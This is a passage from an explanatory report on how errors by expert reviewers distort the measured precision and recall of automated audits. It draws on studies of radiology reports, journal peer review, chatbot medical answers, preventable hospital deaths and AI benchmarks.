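At the opposite extreme, the audit and the reviewer never miss the same error or raise the same false alarm. The audit misses 20 errors and the reviewer misses 30, so they agree on only 50 flags. This could happen if the audit were good at catching wrong numbers and the reviewer at catching wrong judgments. The table shows the range at a prevalence of 10%.

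| How the mistakes are related | Records that both flag | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap | 50 | 40% | 57% |
| Unrelated | 57 | 46% | 65% |
| Halfway from unrelated to the greatest overlap | 72 | 58% | 82% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 88 | 70% | 100% |
| True values | | 64% | 80% |

In the halfway case, measured recall is slightly too high and measured precision is still too low. Measured recall becomes too high once the two agree on more than about 70 records, and measured precision does so only once they agree on more than 80. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone where in this range an evaluation falls.

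Even a modest tendency for the audit and the reviewer to find the same errors can inflate measured recall. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with a prevalence of 20% and a reference test that finds half of the cases and raises no false alarms. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, a new test with a true recall of 80% also has a measured recall of 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick patients, the measured recall rises to 96%, because the new test is more likely to find the cases that the reference finds than the cases it misses.

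Shared false alarms inflate measured precision most when errors are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the audit in the running example has a true precision of about 14%. If it flags everything that the reviewer flags, its measured precision is about 47%, although only 7 of the 27 agreed errors are real. If the audit's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, measured precision is about 11%. In Foody's example, where prevalence is 10%, a classifier that repeats every mistake in the reference has a measured precision of 65%, more than twice its true precision of 31%.

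Even when the audit and the reviewer share mistakes, the audit can look worse than it is. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (2012) considers a test and a reference that both have a recall and specificity of 80%. When their mistakes are moderately related, the test's measured recall is too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence, and the reverse holds for specificity. If "moderately" means a correlation of 0.4, the formula shows measured recall switching from too low to too high at a prevalence of about 47%. Below that, the reference's false alarms lower measured recall more than the shared mistakes raise it.

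The direction of the bias in measured precision and recall depends on how many mistakes the audit and the reviewer share. If their mistakes are unrelated, measured recall is too low, and measured precision usually is too. If they share enough mistakes, both scores are too high. Chavoshi and colleagues considered a model with a true recall and specificity of 95%, at a prevalence of 10%. They calculated that with a labeler whose recall was 90% and specificity 95%, the highest and lowest possible values of measured recall were 37 percentage points apart.

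They also found that a labeler's specificity matters more than its recall when cases are rare. Raising specificity from 90% to 100% narrowed the range by up to 24 points, compared with up to 6 points for the same improvement in recall. This favors a reviewer who flags only clear errors if the evaluator mainly wants to measure an audit's recall on rare errors. Such a reviewer will probably miss more doubtful errors, which lowers the audit's measured precision.

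Mistakes that an audit shares with the reviewer can also make it outscore a better audit. A program that copied the reviewer's verdicts would score 100% on precision and recall. The perfect audit, judged by the same reviewer at 10% prevalence, would score 70% on precision and 80% on recall.

### Proofreading radiology reports

Low prevalence kept precision low in Kim and colleagues' 2026 audit of radiology reports. With a single prompt, the audit flagged about 190 of the 1,000 reports, and 12 of those contained a real error, a precision of 6.3%. Removing everything except the findings before the check raised precision to 7.9%, with 13 real errors. The three-pass version raised it to 15.9% (95% confidence interval 9% to 25%), with 14 real errors among 88 flags, almost entirely by reducing false alarms.

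These figures are consistent with an earlier test of GPT-4 on 10,000 head CT reports that physicians had deemed free of errors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to find 96 errors in those reports, with a precision of 5%, in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*. They judged 14% of the false alarms potentially useful, and counting those as correct would raise the precision to roughly 18%.

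Precision is low in both studies mostly because errors are rare. Errors are far more common in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models check medical physics calculations, half of which contain a planted error. The paper therefore uses the models' measured detection and false-alarm rates to calculate what precision would be if only 1% of calculations were wrong. This assumes that models would detect real errors as often as the planted ones, most of which are large.

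How Kim and colleagues set their reference also affects the precision figures. The two physicians who checked each flag and the two radiologists who decided the final label had 8 to 10 years of experience. In a practice round on 50 other reports, the reviewers agreed on 47. The preprint, *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes a simpler procedure, in which one physician and then one radiologist reviewed each flagged report and resolved disagreements by consensus. Both papers report the same precision figures.

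The reviewers saw the model's reasons for each flag on the same screen where they accepted or rejected it, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could lead them to uphold a false alarm. But they also counted typing errors and anything they could not confirm from the images as false alarms. Kim and colleagues therefore regard their measured precision as probably a lower bound, which is reasonable if wrongly upheld flags were rare.

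The equation for measured precision shows how much depends on that condition. If 18 of the 88 flags were real errors, and the reviewers upheld 70% of the real errors and 2% of the false alarms, they would have upheld about 14 flags, as they did. They would also have upheld about 14 if only 7 flags were real errors and they upheld 90% of these and 10% of the false alarms. The true precision would be about 20% in the first case and 8% in the second.

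The comparison between the three versions is probably more reliable than any single precision figure, since the same reviewers applied the same rules to all of them. If the reviewers' error rates are the same for each version, their mistakes shrink the differences in precision but don't change the order. But the error rates may differ slightly, because the best version had already removed many of the easy false alarms. Among 30 sampled from those that remained, 16 were objections to acceptable wording and 13 were claims of a contradiction that the report did not support. Flags like these may take more judgment to reject than a claimed mismatch between two dates.

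If one expert had reread all 1,000 reports, the study could have reported recall, but the figure would have been unreliable. An expert with a specificity of 98% would wrongly flag about 20 reports, more than the 14 errors that the study confirmed. If there were 20 real errors and the expert found 14 of them, a perfect audit would have a measured recall of about 42%.

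## Errors that a single reviewer misses

The second reviewer in the running example finds 70% of the real errors. That rate is plausible for a radiologist proofreading short reports, but people reviewing other material have found only 30%, 20% or 5% of the errors. The rate depends heavily on whether the reviewer has to search for errors or only judge a passage that someone else has pointed out.

### Finding an error and judging one

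To catch an error in a long text, a reviewer has to check the right passage and then recognize that it is wrong. If $s$ is the probability that the reviewer properly checks the passage, and $j$ the probability of recognizing the error after checking, the reviewer's recall is

$$r_R = s \times j$$

A reviewer who checks only 60% of the passages and recognizes 95% of the errors in them finds 57% of all the errors. If someone points out every suspicious passage, the same reviewer recognizes 95% of all the errors.

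A reviewer who skims can miss many errors and still be right about nearly everything they flag, because skipping passages at random reduces false alarms in the same proportion as correct flags. Skipped passages get the same "no error" label as passages the reviewer checked and approved, so the reference labels don't reveal the skimming.

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) show in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* how hard errors can be to find. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published report on a stem-cell treatment. The report had 39 discrepancies, defined as pairs of statements that could not both be true. For instance, it gave the change in oxygen uptake from 1,546 to 1,539 ml per minute as −29.3 instead of −7. It also gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which would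 be 36.2 people.

Anyone who knows where to look can confirm these two with a calculator. Yet the readers found only 4.7% of the discrepancies on average. Most of them (62%) found none, and 82% missed even the most noticeable one.

Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time of 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. A paid expert with more time would presumably do better than the readers as a whole, half of whom were medical students. Many readers also did not keep to the task. Only 30% later described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables, and many said they had read for the conclusions or compared the two groups of patients.

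Long documents and rare errors make this drift more likely. In the set of 95,582 radiology reports, a reader would go through about 20 correct reports for each one with an error. For *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency in Clinical Trial Workflows*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) needed a reference for hundreds of facts from trial protocols, some more than 100 pages long, and concluded that a small group of experts could not realistically guarantee a complete one. Omissions are particularly hard to find. As *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, points out, the reviewer has to notice something that is not there.

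### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, by planting errors in papers sent to them for review. Each reviewer received the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine.

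Some of the reviewers had training after the first paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that the two trained groups then found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months later the advantage had gone. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

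A reviewer may notice more errors than they list. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, unknowingly took part in another *BMJ* experiment, in which none of about 300 reviewers found more than five of eight planted errors. She wrote in a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable and offered to take a closer look if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. An evaluator who treated her review as a complete list would have labeled every other error "no error", although she had never claimed to have checked the rest.

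Early stopping probably doesn't explain most of the misses in the 607-reviewer study, though. Reviewers who did not reject a paper had less reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who rejected one. Reviewers found biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

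The rates are also low for real errors, not just planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. However, journal reviewers also have to advise on publication, so an expert whose only task is to list errors should find more of them.

### Chatbot answers to medical questions

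In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people and a language model look for errors in the same 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, then asked further reviewers to judge the findings. For 140 of the answers, the chatbot had been told to insert a factual error. Cecil and Freedman split the answers into sections at line breaks.

The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. The main analysis covers 1,741 sections, each read by at least two annotators who all agreed that it contained a claim. The annotators disagreed about whether there was an error in 402 of these sections. They agreed on the other 1,339, finding an error in only six.

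GPT-5 then checked the sections and gave a short reason for each flag. This produced a pool of 834 sections for adjudication:

- 402 on which the annotators disagreed
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 that should have contained an inserted error but that nobody had flagged
- 8 that annotators had flagged and GPT-5 had not

Each section went to at least one of 21 general practitioners, who relied on their own knowledge, and at least one of 156 fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence. The general practitioners found errors in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%).

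Cecil and Freedman combined each group's verdicts with the unanimous first-pass labels to make two references. They left out sections where adjudicators of the same type disagreed.

| Verdicts being scored | Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | With medical experts' verdicts | 87% | 21% |
| Individual annotators | With fact-checkers' verdicts | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Unanimous first-pass labels only | 2% | 83% |
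| GPT-5 | With medical experts' verdicts | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | With fact-checkers' verdicts | 90% | 80% |

Individual annotators missed about four out of five errors, but most of their flags were right. GPT-5 found far more errors, though it missed some that the annotators caught.

Measured against the unanimous labels, GPT-5's precision was only about 2%. Those labels contained six errors, and five of the model's flags counted as correct while roughly 250 counted as false alarms. This is an extreme case, because requiring unanimity leaves out every error that only some annotators noticed. A single annotator would have been a better reference but still a bad one, since a model with a true precision of 90% would have a measured precision of about 19% if the reviewer's recall were 21% and the misses were unrelated.

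A reviewer's overall impression of an answer would not have helped much in finding errors. The annotators also rated each answer as a whole, and most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average rating had an error in at least one section.

#### How far the adjudicators agreed

Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 92 (81%). Two fact-checkers agreed on 137 of 203 (67%). Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 for the experts and 0.15 for the fact-checkers, partly because most verdicts were "error", which makes agreement by chance likely.

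The medical experts and fact-checkers agreed about 73% of the time. In one answer, a chatbot stated that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. The medical expert accepted this, but the fact-checker found no evidence for it and took that as a sign that the chatbot had made it up. Cecil and Freedman could not tell how much of the disagreement came from slips and how much from differences of opinion, and they advise against treating any single verdict as final.

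#### The influence of comments

The adjudicators also read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, without knowing who or what had written them. The medical experts judged that there was an error 65% of the time before considering the comments and about 85% of the time afterward.

Sometimes an expert recognized an error only after reading GPT-5's comment. One answer listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools, and the medical expert at first saw nothing wrong. GPT-5 commented that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically does not cause greasy stools. The expert then wrote "I was initially wrong" and called the answer's claim a major error. The expert evidently knew enough to judge the claim but had not noticed the problem.

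But the follow-up question told the experts to assume that the comments were correct. In 12% of their judgments, the experts had first answered that they would need to do research. They changed nearly all of these answers to "error" after seeing the comments, although the task required no research. The increase from 65% to 85% is therefore weak evidence of additional errors. The comments may have influenced even the 65%, because the experts could go back and change their first answers.

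#### What the recall figures depend on

GPT-5's own flags helped build the references, which gave it an advantage. To measure this advantage, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times and scored the new flags against the same references. Median precision fell from 90% to 81–82%, and median recall fell to 67% with the medical experts' verdicts and 74% with the fact-checkers'. Nine runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash had similar precision and recall of 59% and 65%, respectively. Precision may have fallen partly because some of the new flags were real errors that no adjudicator had seen.

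At least 900 sections were labeled "no error" in the references without any adjudicator reading them, because neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged them. Any errors in those sections would lower everyone's recall, and other methods are needed to estimate how many there are.

On the other hand, differences in the instructions made the annotators look worse than they were. Under their guidelines, they did not need to verify citations, whereas the medical experts' instructions listed incorrect or nonexistent publications as examples of minor errors. In about a fifth of the sections that the adjudicators judged wrong, at least one comment concerned citations. But the annotators also missed more serious errors. In 35% of their initial judgments, the medical experts saw an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

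Cecil and Freedman then examined MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. Most answers had been checked by only one annotator. Medical experts reviewed 124 sections on which GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed. They found errors that the annotators had missed in 51 of the 65 sections flagged only by GPT-5 (78%), and errors that GPT-5 had missed in 32 of the 59 flagged only by the annotators (54%).

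MedExpert's annotators looked mainly for errors that could harm patients, while the adjudicators used a wider definition of error. Under MedExpert's rules, a false claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus, would probably count as an error, but one about the use of stirrups during the test might not. Cecil and Freedman therefore caution against treating their result as an audit of MedExpert by its own rules. The 78% also applies only to disputed sections, which are not typical of the dataset.

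### Missed labels in short texts

People also miss things in single-sentence texts, so length cannot be the only reason. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) studied labels from the language-learning company Duolingo that record what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Most sentences reveal nothing of the kind, and annotators often worked through batches of more than 10,000.

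Gao and colleagues had annotators relabel a subset of the sentences under more detailed guidelines. Measured against the new labels, the original labels had precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5. For example, the original labels omitted "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

Some of these apparent misses arose because the new guidelines changed what counted. The subset also overrepresented sentences on which a model disagreed with the old labels, and only one annotator per language did the initial relabeling. The paper reports a kappa between old and new labels of 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female", which is hard to reconcile with its precision and recall figures, since these imply a kappa above 0.8 for at least one of them. The recall of 0.5 is therefore a rough figure at best.

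### Whether a senior expert misses less

Many of the people in these studies were not senior experts, and knowledge of the field clearly helps. In Zhou and colleagues' test of 120 radiology report errors, people without medical training found 38%, doctors from outside radiology 66% and radiologists about 80%. The people without medical training also raised far more false alarms. Seniority within the profession can help too. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 reports with planted errors in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, compared with 80.0% for attending radiologists and residents.

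The advantage is not reliable, however. Zhou and colleagues' senior radiologists did no better than the junior ones. Among Cole and colleagues' readers, the number of papers published correlated at only 0.13 with the number of discrepancies found. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, a report on a randomized trial, notes that academic rank and research training do not predict how well someone reviews manuscripts.

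In Cecil and Freedman's first pass, the medical professionals had the lowest recall. They found 12% of the errors listed in the medical experts' reference, while the students found 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups read different sections, so the comparison is rough. Looking things up may have mattered more than credentials, since the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory.

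Two equally good experts can also miss different errors. Zhou and colleagues' senior radiologists found 76% and 80% of the errors overall. One found 81% of the omissions but only 53% of the unwarranted additions, while the other found 66% of the omissions and 89% of the additions. There were only 32 omissions and 19 additions, so chance could explain part of the difference. Still, an audit that was good at finding additions would probably score better against the second radiologist's list than against the first's.

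A reviewer is less likely to find every error under ordinary working conditions. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a senior radiologist had already reviewed each of the 95,582 reports as part of the hospital's routine, but two other senior radiologists later found errors in 4.6% of them. The routine review may have removed many more errors, so its recall can't be calculated from this figure.

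Those two radiologists did not find all the same errors either. Before they settled their differences, their kappa for whether a report contained an error was 0.783. If each had flagged about 4.6% of the reports, about a fifth of each radiologist's flags would have been missing from the other's list, though some of these may have been differences of opinion rather than misses.

Even a long, deliberate search may not find every discrepancy. Cole and colleagues had analyzed the stem-cell report at length before their study and knew of 37 discrepancies. Their 260 readers missed 95% of the discrepancies on average, but found two that Cole and colleagues had missed.

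## Disagreement between experts about what counts as an error

Cole and colleagues could count the discrepancies their readers missed because two figures that contradict each other cannot both be right. Many of the errors that audits look for are less clear-cut. When one expert flags an item and an equally good expert passes it, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have had different information, applied different standards or held different views.

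### Four sources of disagreement

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them made a slip. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, analyzed reviews in which physicians judged whether better care would have prevented a patient's death. The physicians answered on a five-point scale and then gave the chance as a percentage. In three of about 630 British reviews, the physician chose "definitely yes" and then put the chance at 0%, 4% or 5%, probably because of momentary confusion about the scale. Taking the majority answer of several reviewers corrects most such slips. If each of three reviewers has an independent 5% chance of slipping on an item, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

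Missing information is different, because everyone who reads the same record lacks the same facts. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether models can diagnose emergency patients from what the record contained on admission. They had a language model audit the recorded diagnoses and mark those that the record did not support. If a patient came from another hospital where a scan had confirmed the diagnosis, the scan might not be in the record, and the audit would then mark a correct diagnosis as unsupported. Ten experts reading the same record could unanimously make the same mistake, and they would need the scan to correct it.

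Experts can also see the same flaw and differ on whether it is serious enough to count. Many North American radiologists score one another's earlier reports with RADPEER, in which 1 means agreement and 2 means the first radiologist missed a diagnosis that radiologists would not usually make. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) cites earlier work in which individual radiologists at one institution gave a 2 in 0% to 7.3% of cases. It also cites a study in which reviewers gave a 1 but criticized the report in their comments. Adding reviewers averages their thresholds, and the average may not be the threshold the evaluator wants, so a written rule with examples is more useful.

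Finally, competent experts may hold different views about what counts as an error. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reviews of machine-learning papers, describes a reviewer who objected that a paper had only conjectured one of its claims and not proved it. The reviewed paper had called the claim a conjecture and given partial support for it. *PRISM* counts the objection as valid, but a reviewer who accepts clearly labeled conjectures has not overlooked anything. Suppose 60% of experts would call this a flaw. The majority of a three-person panel would then call it a flaw about 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of several hundred almost always would, but 40% of experts would still disagree. Adding reviewers measures the split more precisely but doesn't establish which side is right.

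Differences of opinion cast doubt on the assumption that every item either is or isn't an error. If experts disagree only about the threshold for an error, evaluators can set a rule that settles each item's status, but the scores then hold only under that rule. When the disagreement comes from a slip or missing information, the item still has a definite status, but evaluators can't assume that everything the expert flags is an error.

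Two reviewers can list different errors without disagreeing. In PRISM, 83.6% of the confirmed flaws from human reviewers were each raised by only one reviewer. The language model that checked the flaws against the papers confirmed 94.2% of those raised by one reviewer and 96.4% of those raised by several. It was biased toward confirming flaws, so both percentages are probably too high, but the small gap between them suggests that most flaws raised by one reviewer were ones the others had missed or left out.

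### How often experts agree

In O'Keeffe and colleagues' pilot program at a Canadian practice, ten radiologists reviewed 1,705 earlier reports by their peers. They agreed with 99.1% of the reports and recorded a difference in diagnosis in 12. Most scans are routine, so this high rate of agreement is little evidence of how experts handle doubtful ones.

In the earlier kappa example, two reviewers each flagged 50 of 1,000 items, but only 20 items were flagged by both. They agreed on 94% of the items, and kappa was 0.37. If they reviewed another 9,000 items and flagged none of them, their agreement would rise to 99.4%, but kappa would rise only to about 0.40, and each reviewer would still have flagged only 40% of the items the other flagged. The radiologists' 99.1% is compatible with a similar pattern. Only one colleague reviewed each report, and nobody asked for a third opinion on the 12 disputed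 ones, so the program could not show how many of those criticisms another radiologist would have shared.

Agreement can be low even when reviewers have all the relevant text in front of them. *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction* (Work, Bentley and Schlegel, 2025), a conference abstract from the company Reliant AI, describes a test in which three people checked 72 facts that a language model had extracted from summaries of medical studies. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two reviewers), was 0.204, not much better than the agreement among Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators. The reviewers disagreed most about descriptions of the study population, probably because they had different ideas of how much detail a correct description needs. But they also often disagreed about the type of measure, which had only two possible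 answers.

How much clinicians agree when they review hospital records depends on the question they are asked. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) collected 23 studies in which clinicians reviewed patients' records. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 on whether medical care had harmed the patient, and from 0.10 to 0.50 on whether a death was preventable.

The same contrast appears when a hospital repeats its own reviews. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the records of deceased patients twice. The two rounds agreed well on whether care had caused harm but only fairly on whether the harm was preventable, regardless of which committee member did the second review. The committee also found more harm the second time. An expert's first list therefore depends partly on when the expert does the review, even without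 a second expert.

### Whether hospital deaths were preventable

The best-known study of this kind of disagreement came out of a dispute over the US Institute of Medicine's 1999 estimate that medical errors in hospitals killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, two physicians who worked with the US Department of Veterans Affairs, responded in 2001 with a paper subtitled "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer".

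The original study took deaths at seven veterans' hospitals in 1995 and 1996 and excluded patients who had been admitted for comfort care or had advanced cancer, which left 111 deaths. According to Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' 2016 reanalysis, 13 practicing physicians wrote 383 reviews, spread very unevenly, with 49 deaths reviewed once and 14 reviewed twelve or more times. The physicians had a day of training that aimed to keep them from misunderstanding the form or overlooking part of the record, but not to make them agree, so that any remaining differences would be matters of opinion.

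The initial results resembled those of earlier studies. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reported that the physicians judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". But in almost every case where one physician blamed an error for the death, most of the other reviewers did not. After allowing for this disagreement, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived for at least three more months in good health if their care had been optimal.

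The drop from 6% to 0.5% reflects both a correction for disagreement and a stricter criterion, which also requires three months of good health. The 2016 reanalysis applied only the correction and still got less than 1%, so the correction accounts for most of the drop.

A hypothetical example shows how adding reviewers can shrink an estimate this much. Suppose that for 2% of deaths, 70% of physicians would call the death preventable, and for the other 98%, only 7% would.

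| Physicians per death | Deaths that the majority calls preventable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 2.0% |

When only one physician reviews each death, most of the "preventable" labels come from the large group of cases in which few colleagues would agree with the label. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) later pointed out that most US estimates of preventable deaths relied on one to three reviewers per case.

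An audit that exactly reproduced the majority view of all physicians would score poorly when judged against a single physician's review. It would flag the 2% of deaths that the majority would flag, and the physician would uphold 70% of those flags. But the physician would also flag deaths that the audit did not, amounting to nearly 7% of all deaths, so the audit's measured recall would be only 17%.

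#### How many reviewers it takes

In the 2016 reanalysis, only 23% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths. Another 17% came from some physicians being consistently stricter than others, which is the threshold problem again. The remaining 60% was specific to a physician's reading of one case. It includes both slips and real differences of opinion, which the data cannot separate because no physician reviewed the same death twice.

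The share that comes from the cases themselves is the *reliability* of a single review. If $\rho$ is that share, the average of $k$ independent reviews has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With a $\rho$ of 0.25, about the average of the American and British figures, three reviewers together reach a reliability of 0.5. Reaching 0.8, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a decision about an individual death, takes twelve. Their 2019 review gives a range of 8 to 17 reviewers when kappa is 0.35, which by this formula corresponds to reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9.

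Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths and found a single-review reliability of just 0.14. At that level it would take about 25 reviewers to reach 0.8. (The paper gives the reliability of four reviewers as 0.68, but the formula gives 0.39.)

High reliability means that another panel of similar physicians would give much the same average, not that the average is right. A writer for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suspected that many of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that medical error was less common than people said. A bias that all reviewers share produces no disagreement, so neither the formula nor a larger panel would reveal it. Lucian Leape, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine report, objected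 that the sample was too small and called the correction "statistical torturing". His complaint about sample size is fair, especially as nearly half of the deaths had only one review. But the British data, which had at least two reviews of each of 191 deaths, led to the same conclusion.

### One label or a distribution of opinion

There are practical reasons to give each item a single label. A hospital either corrects a report or leaves it alone, and the usual calculations of precision and recall require a yes or a no for each item. Evaluators can choose a labeling rule in advance, such as a panel's majority vote, and state that the scores apply under that rule. Most studies of preventable deaths borrow their rule from injury law and count a death as preventable if there was a more than 50% chance that better care would have prevented it.

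Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, object that a cutoff throws away information. If 100 deaths each had a 60% chance of being preventable, better care would have saved about 60 of the patients, but the cutoff counts all 100 deaths as preventable. At a 20% chance each, better care would have saved about 20, but the cutoff counts none. They would average the reviewers' percentages instead.

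The choice makes a large difference to the veterans' data. The average percentage across the 383 reviews was 12.4%, which at face value means that about one death in eight in the sample was preventable. The corrected count of deaths above the 50% cutoff was under 1%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on what the many small percentages mean. If a reviewer's 10% reflects a real one-in-ten chance that the death was preventable, the cutoff misses the preventable deaths among these cases. If it only expresses a vague sense that care could have been better, adding up the percentages overstates the number of preventable deaths.

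Manaseki-Holland and colleagues see no evidence that physicians' percentage estimates do more than rank cases, and would rather ask reviewers how good the care was. That seems right for preventable deaths, where nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Their objection applies less to recording how many experts would call an item an error, because that number isn't an estimate of a hidden probability.

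Suppose five experts check each of an audit's ten flags. All five uphold six of the flags, and two of the five uphold each of the other four. Majority labels give a precision of 60%. Averaging the share of experts who uphold each flag gives (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.4) / 10, or 76%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen expert upholds a randomly chosen flag. Both numbers are correct, but an evaluator who reports only the first hides that the four rejected flags had some support.

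An audit can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. On an item that splits experts 60 to 40, two randomly chosen experts agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while an audit that takes the majority view agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. No audit can do better on that item, so the 40% disagreement is not evidence of a fault in the audit.

However, if one expert in five calls an item an error, we can't tell from that share alone whether the expert holds a defensible minority view or misread the item. Requiring experts to choose a single option also hides whether they considered other options reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines this problem in tests of language models that grade other models' output, where raters either choose one option or mark every option they consider reasonable.

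Suppose ten experts must label an item "error" or "no error", and six choose "error". Those six may be sure it is an error and the other four sure it isn't, or all ten may find both answers reasonable and have picked one because they had to. The forced choices are the same in both cases, but if the audit passes the item, six experts would object in the first case and none in the second. Letting experts mark both answers distinguishes the two cases with little extra work. It would not catch careless mistakes, and an expert who marks both answers too readily could excuse almost any verdict by the audit.

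### What survives a change of reviewer

Evaluating search engines raises the same problem, because people disagree about whether a document is relevant to a query. In 2000, the computer scientist Ellen Voorhees ranked search systems using different assessors' judgments and compared the rankings. The assessors often disagreed, but the rankings stayed largely the same.

A strict expert and a lenient one can score two audits differently but still rank them in the same order. Suppose the audits have true precisions of 64% and 50%. A strict expert upholds 70% of the real errors among their flags and 2% of the false alarms, which gives measured precisions of 46% and 36%. A lenient expert upholds 95% of the real errors and 15% of the false alarms, which gives 66% and 55%. The scores differ by about 20 points between experts, but the better audit stays ahead because each expert upholds real errors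 at the same rate for both audits, and does the same for false alarms.

Li and colleagues tested this on EarlyDx. Four experts independently re-rated 1,000 patient visits, and at least three of them confirmed the audit's verdict in 76% of cases. Individual experts agreed with the audit 67% to 76% of the time, and each expert's average kappa with the other three was between 0.51 and 0.64. Li and colleagues then rescored five models using only the supported diagnoses that at least three experts had confirmed. The scores are F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

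| Model | Audit's labels | Labels confirmed by at least three experts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the benchmark | 0.563 | 0.697 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.055 |
| Nemotron-550B | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.008 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.253 | 0.297 | 0.044 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.216 | 0.253 | 0.037 |

The ranking stayed the same, although some scores rose much more than others. But this is a fairly lenient test, because the experts could remove diagnoses from the audit's list of supported ones but could not add any that the audit had wrongly left out.

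Other choices affected the models' ranking more than the experts did. On the full test set, GLM-5.2 scored 0.37, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.28 and Nemotron-550B scored 0.25, a different order than on the 1,000 visits. When Li and colleagues instead measured how many supported diagnoses appeared among each model's first five answers, Claude ranked first with 0.81, while the trained Qwen model, which had the highest F1, scored only 0.54.

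In PRISM, Phan and colleagues replaced the labels of the language model that normally does the scoring with those of experts. Twenty experienced researchers relabeled parts of the reviews of 30 papers. Phan and colleagues treated these labels as an alternative view rather than the truth, because each was only one person's reading. They also sorted 370 disagreements between the experts and the model by cause. Many were borderline calls about whether a flaw was critical or minor. Others involved flaws so generic that the experts rejected them, though the model had accepted them.

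Most comparisons gave the same result when experts' labels replaced the model's. An automated reviewer called Reviewer2 still found more of the known flaws than the other automated systems, although human reviewers' recall was higher than under the model's labels. The exception was depth of analysis, a score for how much of a review consists of well-grounded evidence. Reviewer2 ranked fifth of six on the full set of papers under the model's labels but first under the experts' labels. It writes in a numbered format, with a heading followed by evidence, and the experts divided this into claims and evidence differently than the model did.

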